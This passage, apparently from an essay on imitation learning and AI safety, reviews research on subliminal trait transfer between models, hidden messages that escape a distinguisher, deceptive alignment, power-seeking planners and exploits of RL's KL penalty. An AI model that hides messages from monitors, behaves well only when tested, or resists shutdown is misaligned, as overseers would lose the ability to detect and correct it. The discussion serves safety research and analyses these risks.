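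Crowdworkers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70 per cent of the imitators' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The table shows how closely the answers matched ChatGPT's style. The last column compares two answers that ChatGPT gave to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit for the match.

| Measure of style | Before imitation | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
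|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |

Accuracy didn't improve in the same way. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after training on the varied conversations. ChatGPT scored 31. In one example, the imitator gave a completely wrong explanation of a technical method in the same confident, well-organised format as ChatGPT.

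Training on about 6,000 questions and answers similar to those in the test raised the same model's score from 20 to 27. Imitation could therefore improve accuracy on tasks the demonstrations covered, but training on varied conversations didn't improve factual knowledge, coding or problem-solving in general. Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to use that knowledge. Using a larger base model improved performance much more than adding imitation data did.

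Log loss probably also favoured the style, because tone and format show in almost every answer, while few answers depend on any particular fact. ChatGPT's extra knowledge resembles a hidden context. If ChatGPT gives a correct date that the smaller model doesn't know, the smaller model may learn to state dates confidently without learning to get them right. Gudibande and colleagues mention a related concern that such training encourages models to guess.

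Some of the style the imitators copied was useful, such as ChatGPT's tendency to avoid toxic language and refuse some requests. But human raters mostly missed the gaps in the imitators' knowledge, so a high rating was poor evidence that an imitator was as accurate as ChatGPT.

These models are now old, and the result doesn't show that imitation can never transfer a skill. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model with improved letter counting answered general instructions, and a student trained on its answers also became better at counting letters. The student's accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points in one setup and by 32.5 points, to 59.8 per cent, in another. A control student, trained on answers from the original model, stayed at 26.6 per cent. The teacher and student started from the same base model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When the student was Nemotron-3-Nano instead, it scored 9.5 per cent,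 about the same as before training.

### Traits that nobody chose to copy

The improvement in letter counting is an example of subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher's trait from data with no apparent connection to it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 in *Subliminal Learning*, and *Nature* published their work in 2026. Their basic experiment works as follows:

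1. Take a language model and give it a trait, such as a love of owls, by fine-tuning it or adding an instruction to its prompt. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue sequences of random numbers.
3. Remove every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the right format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining sequences. This copy is the student.
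5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a control student trained on numbers from a model without the trait.

The original experiments also used code and written reasoning as training data, and tested the transfer of harmful tendencies as well as preferences. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and extended it to actors, politicians and chess moves. They trained each student on 10,000 answers of up to ten numbers each. When the teacher's prompt expressed a love of Donald Trump, a student based on Qwen2.5-7B named him as its favourite politician about 78 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.06 per cent for the control student.

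The effect was stronger for politicians than for animals, and weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers. After training on numbers from teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers, the Qwen student named those animals less often than the control did. The effect was smaller in Gemma 3 than in Qwen, and almost absent in Ministral-8B.

A simple classifier could barely distinguish number sequences by a panda-loving teacher from control sequences (its AUC was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance), so filtering out suspicious numbers would be difficult. Limiting the teacher to single digits made the effect stronger, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

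In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that number frequencies sometimes account for much of the transfer from teacher to student. They replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies. This preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. In earlier tests on larger, instruction-tuned models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

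### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start with the same weights. According to the summary in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a small enough imitation step on any data can't move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own training loss.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its liking for owls is a, and the number it writes is a + b. Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 1, so the teacher now writes 1 instead of 0. The student starts with the same weights and is trained only to write 1. Both weights affect the number equally, so training raises each of them to 0.5. The student now likes owls more than it did, although its training data contained nothing about them.

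A student with a different internal structure might output b − a instead. Training it to output 1 would raise b to 0.5 and lower a to −0.5, which would weaken its preference for owls, the opposite of the same number's effect on the earlier model.

The general argument uses the same idea. Let Δ be the small change in the teacher's weights, and let J(x) describe how the outputs for input x change with the weights. The teacher's outputs then change by about J(x)Δ. A student that starts with the same weights and reduces its squared error moves its weights in the direction J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's change is

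Δ·J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ = ‖J(x)Δ‖²

which is never negative. The input x can be a request for numbers, even if the purpose of Δ was to make the teacher like owls.

The theorem covers one small training step, while real training takes many, and it allows the overlap to be zero. It doesn't predict how strong the student's preference will be. It also assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through a change in its weights, so it doesn't directly cover a teacher that gets the trait from a prompt.

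Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers mostly failed between different base models. Tang and colleagues later used thousands of training runs to test which kinds of similarity matter. For each combination, the table gives the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and the median increase in preference among those students. This share would rarely exceed 5 per cent by chance.

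| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
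| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer does not require a shared base, but it is much stronger with one. The strongest transfer between different models often required long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap in larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model, a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, depending on the training settings. A Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one run.

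Similar internal representations may explain part of this pattern. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) studied steering vectors, which are directions that produce a trait when added to a model's internal activity. A vector from one variant of OLMo 3 helped predict the number sequences that another variant wrote when it had the same trait. This did not work between model families.

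The type of training data also affects what a student copies. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 works in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text, even after filtering. In a separate experiment, they trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and preferences transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But these probabilities covered animal names even where no animal appeared in the text, and removing the names from the loss sharply reduced transfer in the cases they tested. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found no advantage for a shared starting point in any of eight setups, and attributes this to similarities in how separately trained models represent tokens.

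Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Vo and colleagues describe earlier work in which the effect disappeared when researchers trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million parameters.

### How far a copied trait can travel

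*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training can make a student more likely to show traits related to the teacher's preference, as well as the preference itself, so a test for the original preference may miss part of the change. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used students trained on numbers to interpret an image generator's text prompts. The generator then drew the student's preferred animal more often, but preferences for colours and styles didn't carry over to the images.

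Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait survives when each student becomes the next teacher. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to express a preference for owls, then trained ten generations of students from each. Every student was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on numbers generated by the model before it. First-generation students mentioned owls in 55.6 per cent of their answers to questions about animals, and tenth-generation students in 21.1 per cent. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The researchers chose two of the three lineages because many of their teachers' answers passed the filter, so these rates may not be typical.

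The trait could also be present without showing in the answers. When the researchers removed the standard instruction that had appeared in every training prompt, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls. But their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the owl-loving teachers'. Adding a student's shift in activity to the original model made that model mention owls in 19 per cent of answers, even without the instruction. A test of behaviour in one context can therefore miss a trait that appears in another.

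All the teachers in these experiments were language models. A human demonstrator doesn't share starting weights with the student, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a student to pick up a person's love of owls from a list of numbers they wrote. A policy can still copy a person's unintended habits, such as drifting left in a lane, but it does so because the recordings contain them. If a developer replaces human demonstrations with a model's answers, the student may pick up the model's unwanted traits even after the developer removes unwanted behaviour from the data, especially if the two share a base model.

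## Does safety require a policy to match a human in every respect?

Poor imitation may make a robot stack fewer blocks or give a student model a preference for owls. But when a system is powerful enough to endanger everyone, developers need to know which differences from a human could be catastrophic. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced system would probably not cause human extinction if its developers trained it only to imitate people.

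Cohen and Hutter point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let humanity die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any person, and easy to tell from one. But an advanced imitator would probably imitate people well. They conclude that anyone who predicts a catastrophe needs an unusually careful argument, because training steers the system towards being indistinguishable from a human, which is a safe target.

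For safety, this argument requires an imitator to resemble people only in not seizing control of the world and not letting everyone die. An imitator could hum at the wrong times and misjudge yellow lights and still be safe in this sense. But the resemblance must extend to situations that no recording covers and hold almost without exception.

### What people haven't done and what they wouldn't do

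Nobody has ever been able to take total control of humanity, so we can't tell from history how often people would do it if they had the chance. Similarly, a driver whose car can't go faster than 180 kilometres an hour has never driven it at 250, but she might if she had a faster car.

This objection is weaker against the point about extinction, because people who want power usually want other people around, and almost nobody wants their own family to die. But a system that took control without killing everyone would still be a disaster, and it's easy to imagine some people taking control if they could.

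An accurate imitator would also share the limits of human ability. Cohen and Hutter rely on this in discussing an imitator that continues a story about a superintelligence taking over the world. A human author can write that the character succeeds but can't write a plan that would work in reality, so an accurate imitator of the author can't either. This safety comes from the imitator's limited ability rather than its motives, and it may not last if a developer runs a million fast copies at once. No person has ever worked with a million copies of herself, so there are no recordings of what a person would do in that situation.

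A policy that behaved as the human demonstrator would in every situation would seize power as often as that person would. It would therefore be as safe as the person, which might not be safe enough. Developers also couldn't confirm the match from recordings of the person, because these don't include the situations that matter most.

### What a rare act costs in training

Suppose a person would never delete a hospital's only backups, but an imitator gives this act a probability of 0.0001 at every decision. It keeps all the other acts in the right proportions, so each gets 0.9999 times its correct probability. The imitator's expected log loss is then higher than a perfect copy's by

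−ln(0.9999) ≈ 0.0001

nats per decision. (A nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural.) By comparison, a policy that brakes at 79 per cent of yellow lights instead of 80 per cent loses about 0.0003 nats at each light. Training therefore puts less pressure on the imitator to stop deleting backups than to correct a trivial error in braking. Yet in a million decisions, the imitator would delete the backups about 100 times.

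The table shows how the risk grows with the number of decisions. The last column gives the best possible distinguisher's accuracy in classifying the full set of decisions as the person's or the imitator's, when both are equally likely beforehand.

| Decisions | Expected number of forbidden acts | Chance of at least one | Distinguisher's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 50.005% |
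| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 54.8% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 82% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

How easily a distinguisher can detect a bad imitation depends on how much of the imitation's behaviour it observes. In this example, it can identify the bad imitation with certainty only after the act has happened.

To keep the chance of a forbidden act below 1 per cent over a million decisions, the imitator would need to give it a probability of about 1 in 100 million per decision. Justifying so low a figure from recordings alone would take an enormous number of them. If an act never occurs in a million recorded decisions, its true probability could still be as high as 3 in a million, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

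This threatens Cohen and Hutter's conclusion less than it may seem to, because taking over the world requires more than one act. If it took ten steps, each with an independent probability of 0.0001, the chance of completing them all would be 10⁻⁴⁰. The threat is more serious when a single act can do permanent harm, or when the errors aren't independent, for example because part of the system is pursuing a goal and takes every step the goal requires.

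### Asking the demonstrator when unsure

An imitator can avoid many forbidden actions by taking only those it is confident the demonstrator might take. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed such an imitator for environments that never restart. They note that earlier theory assumed the environment restarts after each episode, as if a driver got a new car after every crash.

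Their imitator starts with a set of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a weight. It then does the following at every step:

1. Update the weights according to how well each model has predicted the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. Rank the models by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and the models above it. α is a small number that the developer sets.
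3. For each possible action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it, and take the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, ask the demonstrator to choose the action.

Suppose the imitator keeps two models of a driver at a yellow light. One predicts that she brakes 80 per cent of the time and drives on 20 per cent, and the other predicts 60 and 40 per cent. The imitator brakes 60 per cent of the time, drives on 20 per cent, and asks her the remaining 20 per cent. If it also keeps a model in which she swerves into oncoming traffic 1 per cent of the time, it still never swerves on its own, because the other two models give swerving a probability of zero.

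Let d(a) be the demonstrator's true probability of action a, and q the probability that the imitator asks. As long as the true model is among those kept, the imitator's own probability for a can't exceed d(a), since it uses the lowest estimate. If it asks, the demonstrator takes the action with probability d(a). The total is therefore

P(a) ≤ d(a) + q × d(a) = (1 + q) × d(a)

If the demonstrator would never take an action a, d(a) is zero and so is P(a). The imitator can then take that action only if it drops the true model. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of it ever dropping the true model is at most α/w, where w is the true model's starting weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, the chance is at most 0.1 per cent over the imitator's whole life. By contrast, the imitator in the earlier calculation would take the action about 100 times in a million decisions.

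The guarantee concerns the reverse KL divergence. As long as the true model is among those kept, the imitator causes no events that the demonstrator never would, though the demonstrator may cause some that the imitator wouldn't. Safety under this approach depends on the imitator not adding to the demonstrator's behaviour, and requests for help cover much of what the imitator leaves out.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agency with three clients. The demonstrator recommends restaurants by choosing four yes-or-no features for each request, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 possible models of the demonstrator. A client who always wants a star quits after one recommendation without it, and clients also quit if the pattern of recommendations becomes clearly wrong.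 Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which involved a request. The imitator queried the demonstrator an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit in any run.

In this example, the true model was among the candidates, as the theory requires. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is often unrealistic, because a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. The developer also has to set α well below the true model's starting weight, which nobody knows, and the researchers can't offer general guidance on estimating it.

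The demonstrator must also remain on call indefinitely. The theory limits the requests for help through the sum of q³ over all time, whose expected value is at most

|A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of possible actions. The sum is finite, so the requests must become rarer, but the limit can be extremely high. For the travel agency, where α was 10⁻¹⁴, it comes to about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models start with equal weight. The theorem therefore allows the imitator to ask at every step for longer than anyone could run it, although in the experiment it asked on only about 4 per cent of the requests.

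The protection is also much weaker for events that the demonstrator has even a small chance of causing. Each step can multiply an event's probability by up to 1 + q, and these factors compound. In the travel example, the bound on such an event is below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability of causing it is less than about e to the power −6 × 10¹⁹. The bound therefore doesn't limit the probability of a one-in-a-billion accident, though this doesn't mean that the imitator would cause one more often than the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues say they don't know whether better bounds are possible.

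A practical substitute is to train several imitators and call the demonstrator when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment by Menda and colleagues (2019) in which this method made an imitator more robust. However, several networks trained on the same data may all make the same mistake, and the proof applies only if one of them is right.

### Features left free and messages nobody sees

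A developer who uses a selective similarity metric deliberately lets the policy differ from the human in some ways. Taylor was unsure how safe this is, because a system that doesn't do a task the way a human would may be doing it dangerously.

She had in mind imitators that infer a reward and then model the person as pursuing it imperfectly. Suppose such a model describes a driver's routes by time, tolls and left turns, and each extra minute reduces a route's weight by a factor of e^0.3. A new short cut runs through a building site and saves ten minutes. Under the model, it is e³, or about 20, times as likely as her usual route, so the imitator would take it 95 per cent of the time. The driver would never take it, but the model's features don't include building sites. Those features may have been sufficient for her recorded trips, none of which offered this choice.

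Taylor hoped that an imitator with a poor model of people would at least avoid edge instantiation, in which a system satisfies a goal in an extreme way that its designers didn't foresee. She wanted someone to test whether such an imitator could behave dangerously in a realistic case.

A distinguisher avoids the need for a list of features, but it can penalise only the differences it can detect. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* gives the example of people who always produce photos of drawings of cats. An imitator might produce similar photos with messages hidden in the pixels, and a distinguisher that can't find the messages won't penalise it for them. This resembles subliminal learning, where a simple classifier could barely tell a teacher model's number sequences from ordinary ones.

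Retrodiction, the alternative on the same page, trains the imitator with log loss on people's real answers. The score never depends on the imitator's own photos, so hiding a message well can't improve it. Any probability the imitator gives to photos with messages also leaves less for the photos people really produce.

The table compares the two approaches for an imitator that otherwise copies people perfectly. Each distinguisher receives one photo, which is equally likely to come from a person or the imitator.

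| Share of the imitator's photos with a hidden message | Accuracy of a distinguisher that can't find messages | Accuracy of a distinguisher that can | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 100% | infinite |
| Half | 50% | 75% | 0.69 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 50.005% | 0.0001 |

Log loss penalises frequent messages heavily even if nobody can detect them, but it has almost no effect on rare ones. Retrodiction therefore removes the incentive to hide messages but does not rule them out.

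Retrodiction has its own drawbacks, one of which is that a behaviour can be easy to copy but hard to assign a probability to. For example, an imitator can easily copy someone who picks two large prime numbers and writes down their product. But to work out how likely a given number was, the imitator would need to know whether that number is a product of two such primes, which may take far too long to find out.

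It can also be hard to tell from the log loss alone whether an imitator is any good. People always solve the Sudoku puzzles in Arbital's example, so a distinguisher that checks the solutions can immediately identify an imitator that fails. An average log loss of 3 nats could mean that the imitator is poor or that people's answers are unpredictable. A developer could use the distinguisher to catch obvious failures and log loss to penalise common differences that the distinguisher can't detect.

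### Does copying a planner produce a planner?

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) gives a reason to expect errors that aren't independent. People make many decisions by planning, so a flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn something close to the planning process rather than a long list of separate decisions. But it probably won't learn exactly the right process, and a planner with a slightly different goal might seek power or resources to achieve it. AI safety researchers call such a model a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal.

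In his example, the person plans only a limited time ahead or has a goal they can fully satisfy, and the system learns the same planning or goal without the limit. Suppose a shopkeeper plans a week ahead, and all the recorded orders are for fresh food that spoils within a week. A planner that thinks years ahead would place the same orders, so both would have the same log loss. When the shop starts selling tinned food, the long-term planner might buy up the region's supply to control the price. It would do so at every opportunity, rather than once in 10,000 decisions.

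Krueger was very unsure how serious this problem is. He noted that mistakes in copying a person might be fairly harmless, and that developers could choose models that can't easily learn to plan. The person might also know things that the imitator doesn't, and the imitator might then learn something very different from the person's planning.

Cohen and Hutter answer a bolder version of his argument, in which the imitator learns to do something optimally because this is a simpler concept than doing it as a human would. They reply that the imitator has to explain all its data with one model, and that a model in which people act like people in most situations but plan perfectly in a few special ones is more complicated than one in which they always act like people. Even the most careful human planning is nothing like taking over the world to make sure a task succeeds. And no one could accidentally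 collect a dataset of purely optimal actions, since people generally can't recognise which actions are optimal.

This reply doesn't fully address Krueger's example, in which the learned planner is only slightly wrong. Cohen and Hutter come closer when they consider two explanations that differ slightly. They argue that training favours the explanation that fits the data better, so an advanced learner would make the small change that improves the fit. That works if the data distinguish the two explanations. The shopkeeper's orders don't distinguish them, but a large collection of human behaviour shows people stopping when they have enough in many different situations. Krueger's worry is therefore more convincing for an imitator trained on a narrow task than for one trained on a broad record of human life, though even a broad record doesn't show how people would act with vastly more power than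 anyone has had.

A distinguisher might catch a faulty planner if it could judge new situations as well as recorded ones. If an imitator took over an AI laboratory by force, and the person could do so but never does, even a simple distinguisher could probably recognise the difference. To catch a subtler plan, the distinguisher might need to see the imitator's internal computations. But if it is at least as capable as the imitator, noticing that a person wouldn't follow the plan should be no harder than inventing it. However, nobody has a distinguisher this reliable, and developers may build powerful imitators before anyone does.

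Cohen and Hutter also discuss AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that anything able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. They accept that it might, but reply that computing a plan is different from carrying it out. Suppose the imitator predicts how a manager would set up a computer factory, and part of it works out which emails the manager would send. No factory gets built unless something sends those emails. The planning component would be dangerous only if the system applied it to its own outputs and their effects on the world, which predicting the manager doesn't require.

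A planner might instead imitate well during training to avoid being changed, and pursue its own goal later. A 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others described this possibility, known as deceptive alignment. Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt that it would arise in an imitator. First, nothing in the training data shows the imitator's outputs affecting the world, so the planner would have no reason to expect a later chance to act. Second, the planner's only useful contribution during training is to approve the output of the part that imitates people. A component that always outputs "yes" would do this just as well, so each update should tend to weaken the planner. They admit that the second reason isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. For example, the parts that plan and imitate might share weights.

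### Motives that needn't be human

Cohen and Hutter treat resemblance to humans as the source of safety. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this topic in a personal capacity, thinks safety may not require it. His *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. On his reading, they argue that current methods will produce systems with strange, inhuman drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives would take over the world and turn it into something of almost no value to people.

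Carlsmith finds it plausible that the drives will be strange, but he doesn't think disaster follows. A system with inhuman motives will behave oddly on some inputs. This would be catastrophic only if the system received such inputs in practice, they gave it a chance to do serious harm, and it responded by seizing power. In a talk in December 2025, Carlsmith compared such systems to image classifiers. Someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus, a mistake no person would make. Yet classifiers work reasonably well on most new pictures, including many that differ from their training data.

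Developers should probably care most about inputs that give a system a chance to do serious harm. If the system fails on 1 in 10,000 such inputs and receives 1,000 of them, the chance of at least one failure is about 10 per cent. If it receives only ten, the chance is about 0.1 per cent. Limiting how many of these inputs the system receives therefore reduces the risk, even if its motives stay the same.

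Developers want some traits that humans don't have. Many safety researchers want AI systems to accept being shut down or retrained, but people resist being killed or brainwashed, so a perfect copy of a person would presumably resist shutdown and retraining. Carlsmith also observes that most of us wouldn't trust a human with unlimited power over the universe, so making an AI human-like wouldn't make it safe to give it that power.

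He proposes that systems should follow instructions and refuse certain actions outright, such as resisting shutdown or copying themselves out of a developer's control. He compares such a system to an honest person who won't tell a lie even to avoid telling five later, because they aren't trying to minimise the number of lies, even their own. A system with a slightly different idea of honesty might still be safe, just as people who differ slightly about honesty can usually live together. But a system that optimises the whole future for a slightly wrong goal may produce a terrible result.

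A questioner at the talk objected that image classifiers don't search for anything, whereas a system that searches through huge numbers of possible plans may find the rare inputs on which its own judgement fails. Carlsmith agreed that this is a reason to worry. If the system also has long-term goals, it may look for a harmful plan that its list of forbidden actions doesn't quite cover, so its refusals would need to be broad enough to block plans similar to the forbidden ones. He hopes this isn't too difficult but doesn't claim to have shown it.

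Strange motives also make a system harder to predict, since people can't simply ask what they would do in its place. Carlsmith thinks that if systems are smarter than people and have inhuman drives, relying on them to refuse opportunities to seize power is extremely dangerous. He wants such systems to help researchers move quickly to something safer. Philosophy is one area where he does want AIs to be human-like, because they will face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them (*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*).

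He also takes seriously the opposite possibility, that training on so much human writing makes AI systems more human-like than they seem. This could help, because developers could draw on human ideas of honesty and decency. It could also cause trouble, because developers put these systems in a position no person has been in. Some safety measures would be wrong to impose on a human, and a system with a human-like personality might react to them as a human would.

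### What reinforcement learning changes

Developers train frontier language models with reinforcement learning as well as imitation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all leading language models as reinforcement-learning agents with a KL penalty that keeps them close to a purely predictive base model. The penalty is supposed to stop the agent from doing anything the base model wouldn't do.

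This makes small errors in imitation much more dangerous. The policy that best balances the reward against the penalty satisfies

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model gives the forbidden act its probability of 0.0001, and a flaw in the reward gives this act 1 point and everything else 0. With β = 0.1, the act's weight rises by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and its probability rises to 69 per cent. If the base model had given the act a probability of exactly zero, as the person does, no finite reward could have raised it. An error that added only 0.0001 nats to the log loss therefore decides whether the penalty works.

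*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* identifies this weakness in base models that predict by Bayesian reasoning. When these models are uncertain, they give some probability to unlikely actions, which a reinforcement-learning agent can exploit. The paper proposes using the imitator that asks for help as the base model. That imitator itself gives an action no probability if any model it considers plausible rules it out, so the agent has less to exploit. This still requires a demonstrator who can answer and a set of models that includes the true one.

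Cohen and Hutter limit their reassuring conclusion to imitation. They see a serious extinction risk in long-term planning agents, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. Their argument may apply to a language model after pre-training on human text, but the finished product is no longer trained only to be indistinguishable from a human. If it is rewarded for succeeding at a task, training may favour a method that no person would use.

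Reinforcement learning also removes the main advantage of retrodiction, because the reward depends on the policy's own outputs. If a hidden message helped raise the reward, training would again favor producing it. The same could happen with any feature that the reward and the KL penalty both constrain weakly, which makes Taylor's doubts about selective metrics more pressing.

Krueger's argument becomes partly unnecessary when developers train an imitator further with rewards, because rewards for finishing long tasks can teach it to plan without copying people. Reinforcement learning can also discover strategies that nobody demonstrated, so Cohen and Hutter's reply that the data contain no superhuman planning doesn't apply. They also point out that Hubinger and others originally described deceptive alignment in reinforcement-learning agents. Even if they are right that it is unlikely in pure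 imitators, their rebuttal doesn't show that it is unlikely in models trained further with rewards.

Carlsmith's position changes least, because he never assumed the system was a faithful copy of a person. He asks whether it behaves safely on dangerous inputs, which developers can partly test whatever the training method. But reinforcement learning can teach a system to search harder for ways to succeed, and may weaken any human-like habits the system learned from text. Tests also become less informative if the system behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Carlsmith therefore thinks researchers must rule out such deception by other means before relying on experiments to predict how a system will behave in new situations.
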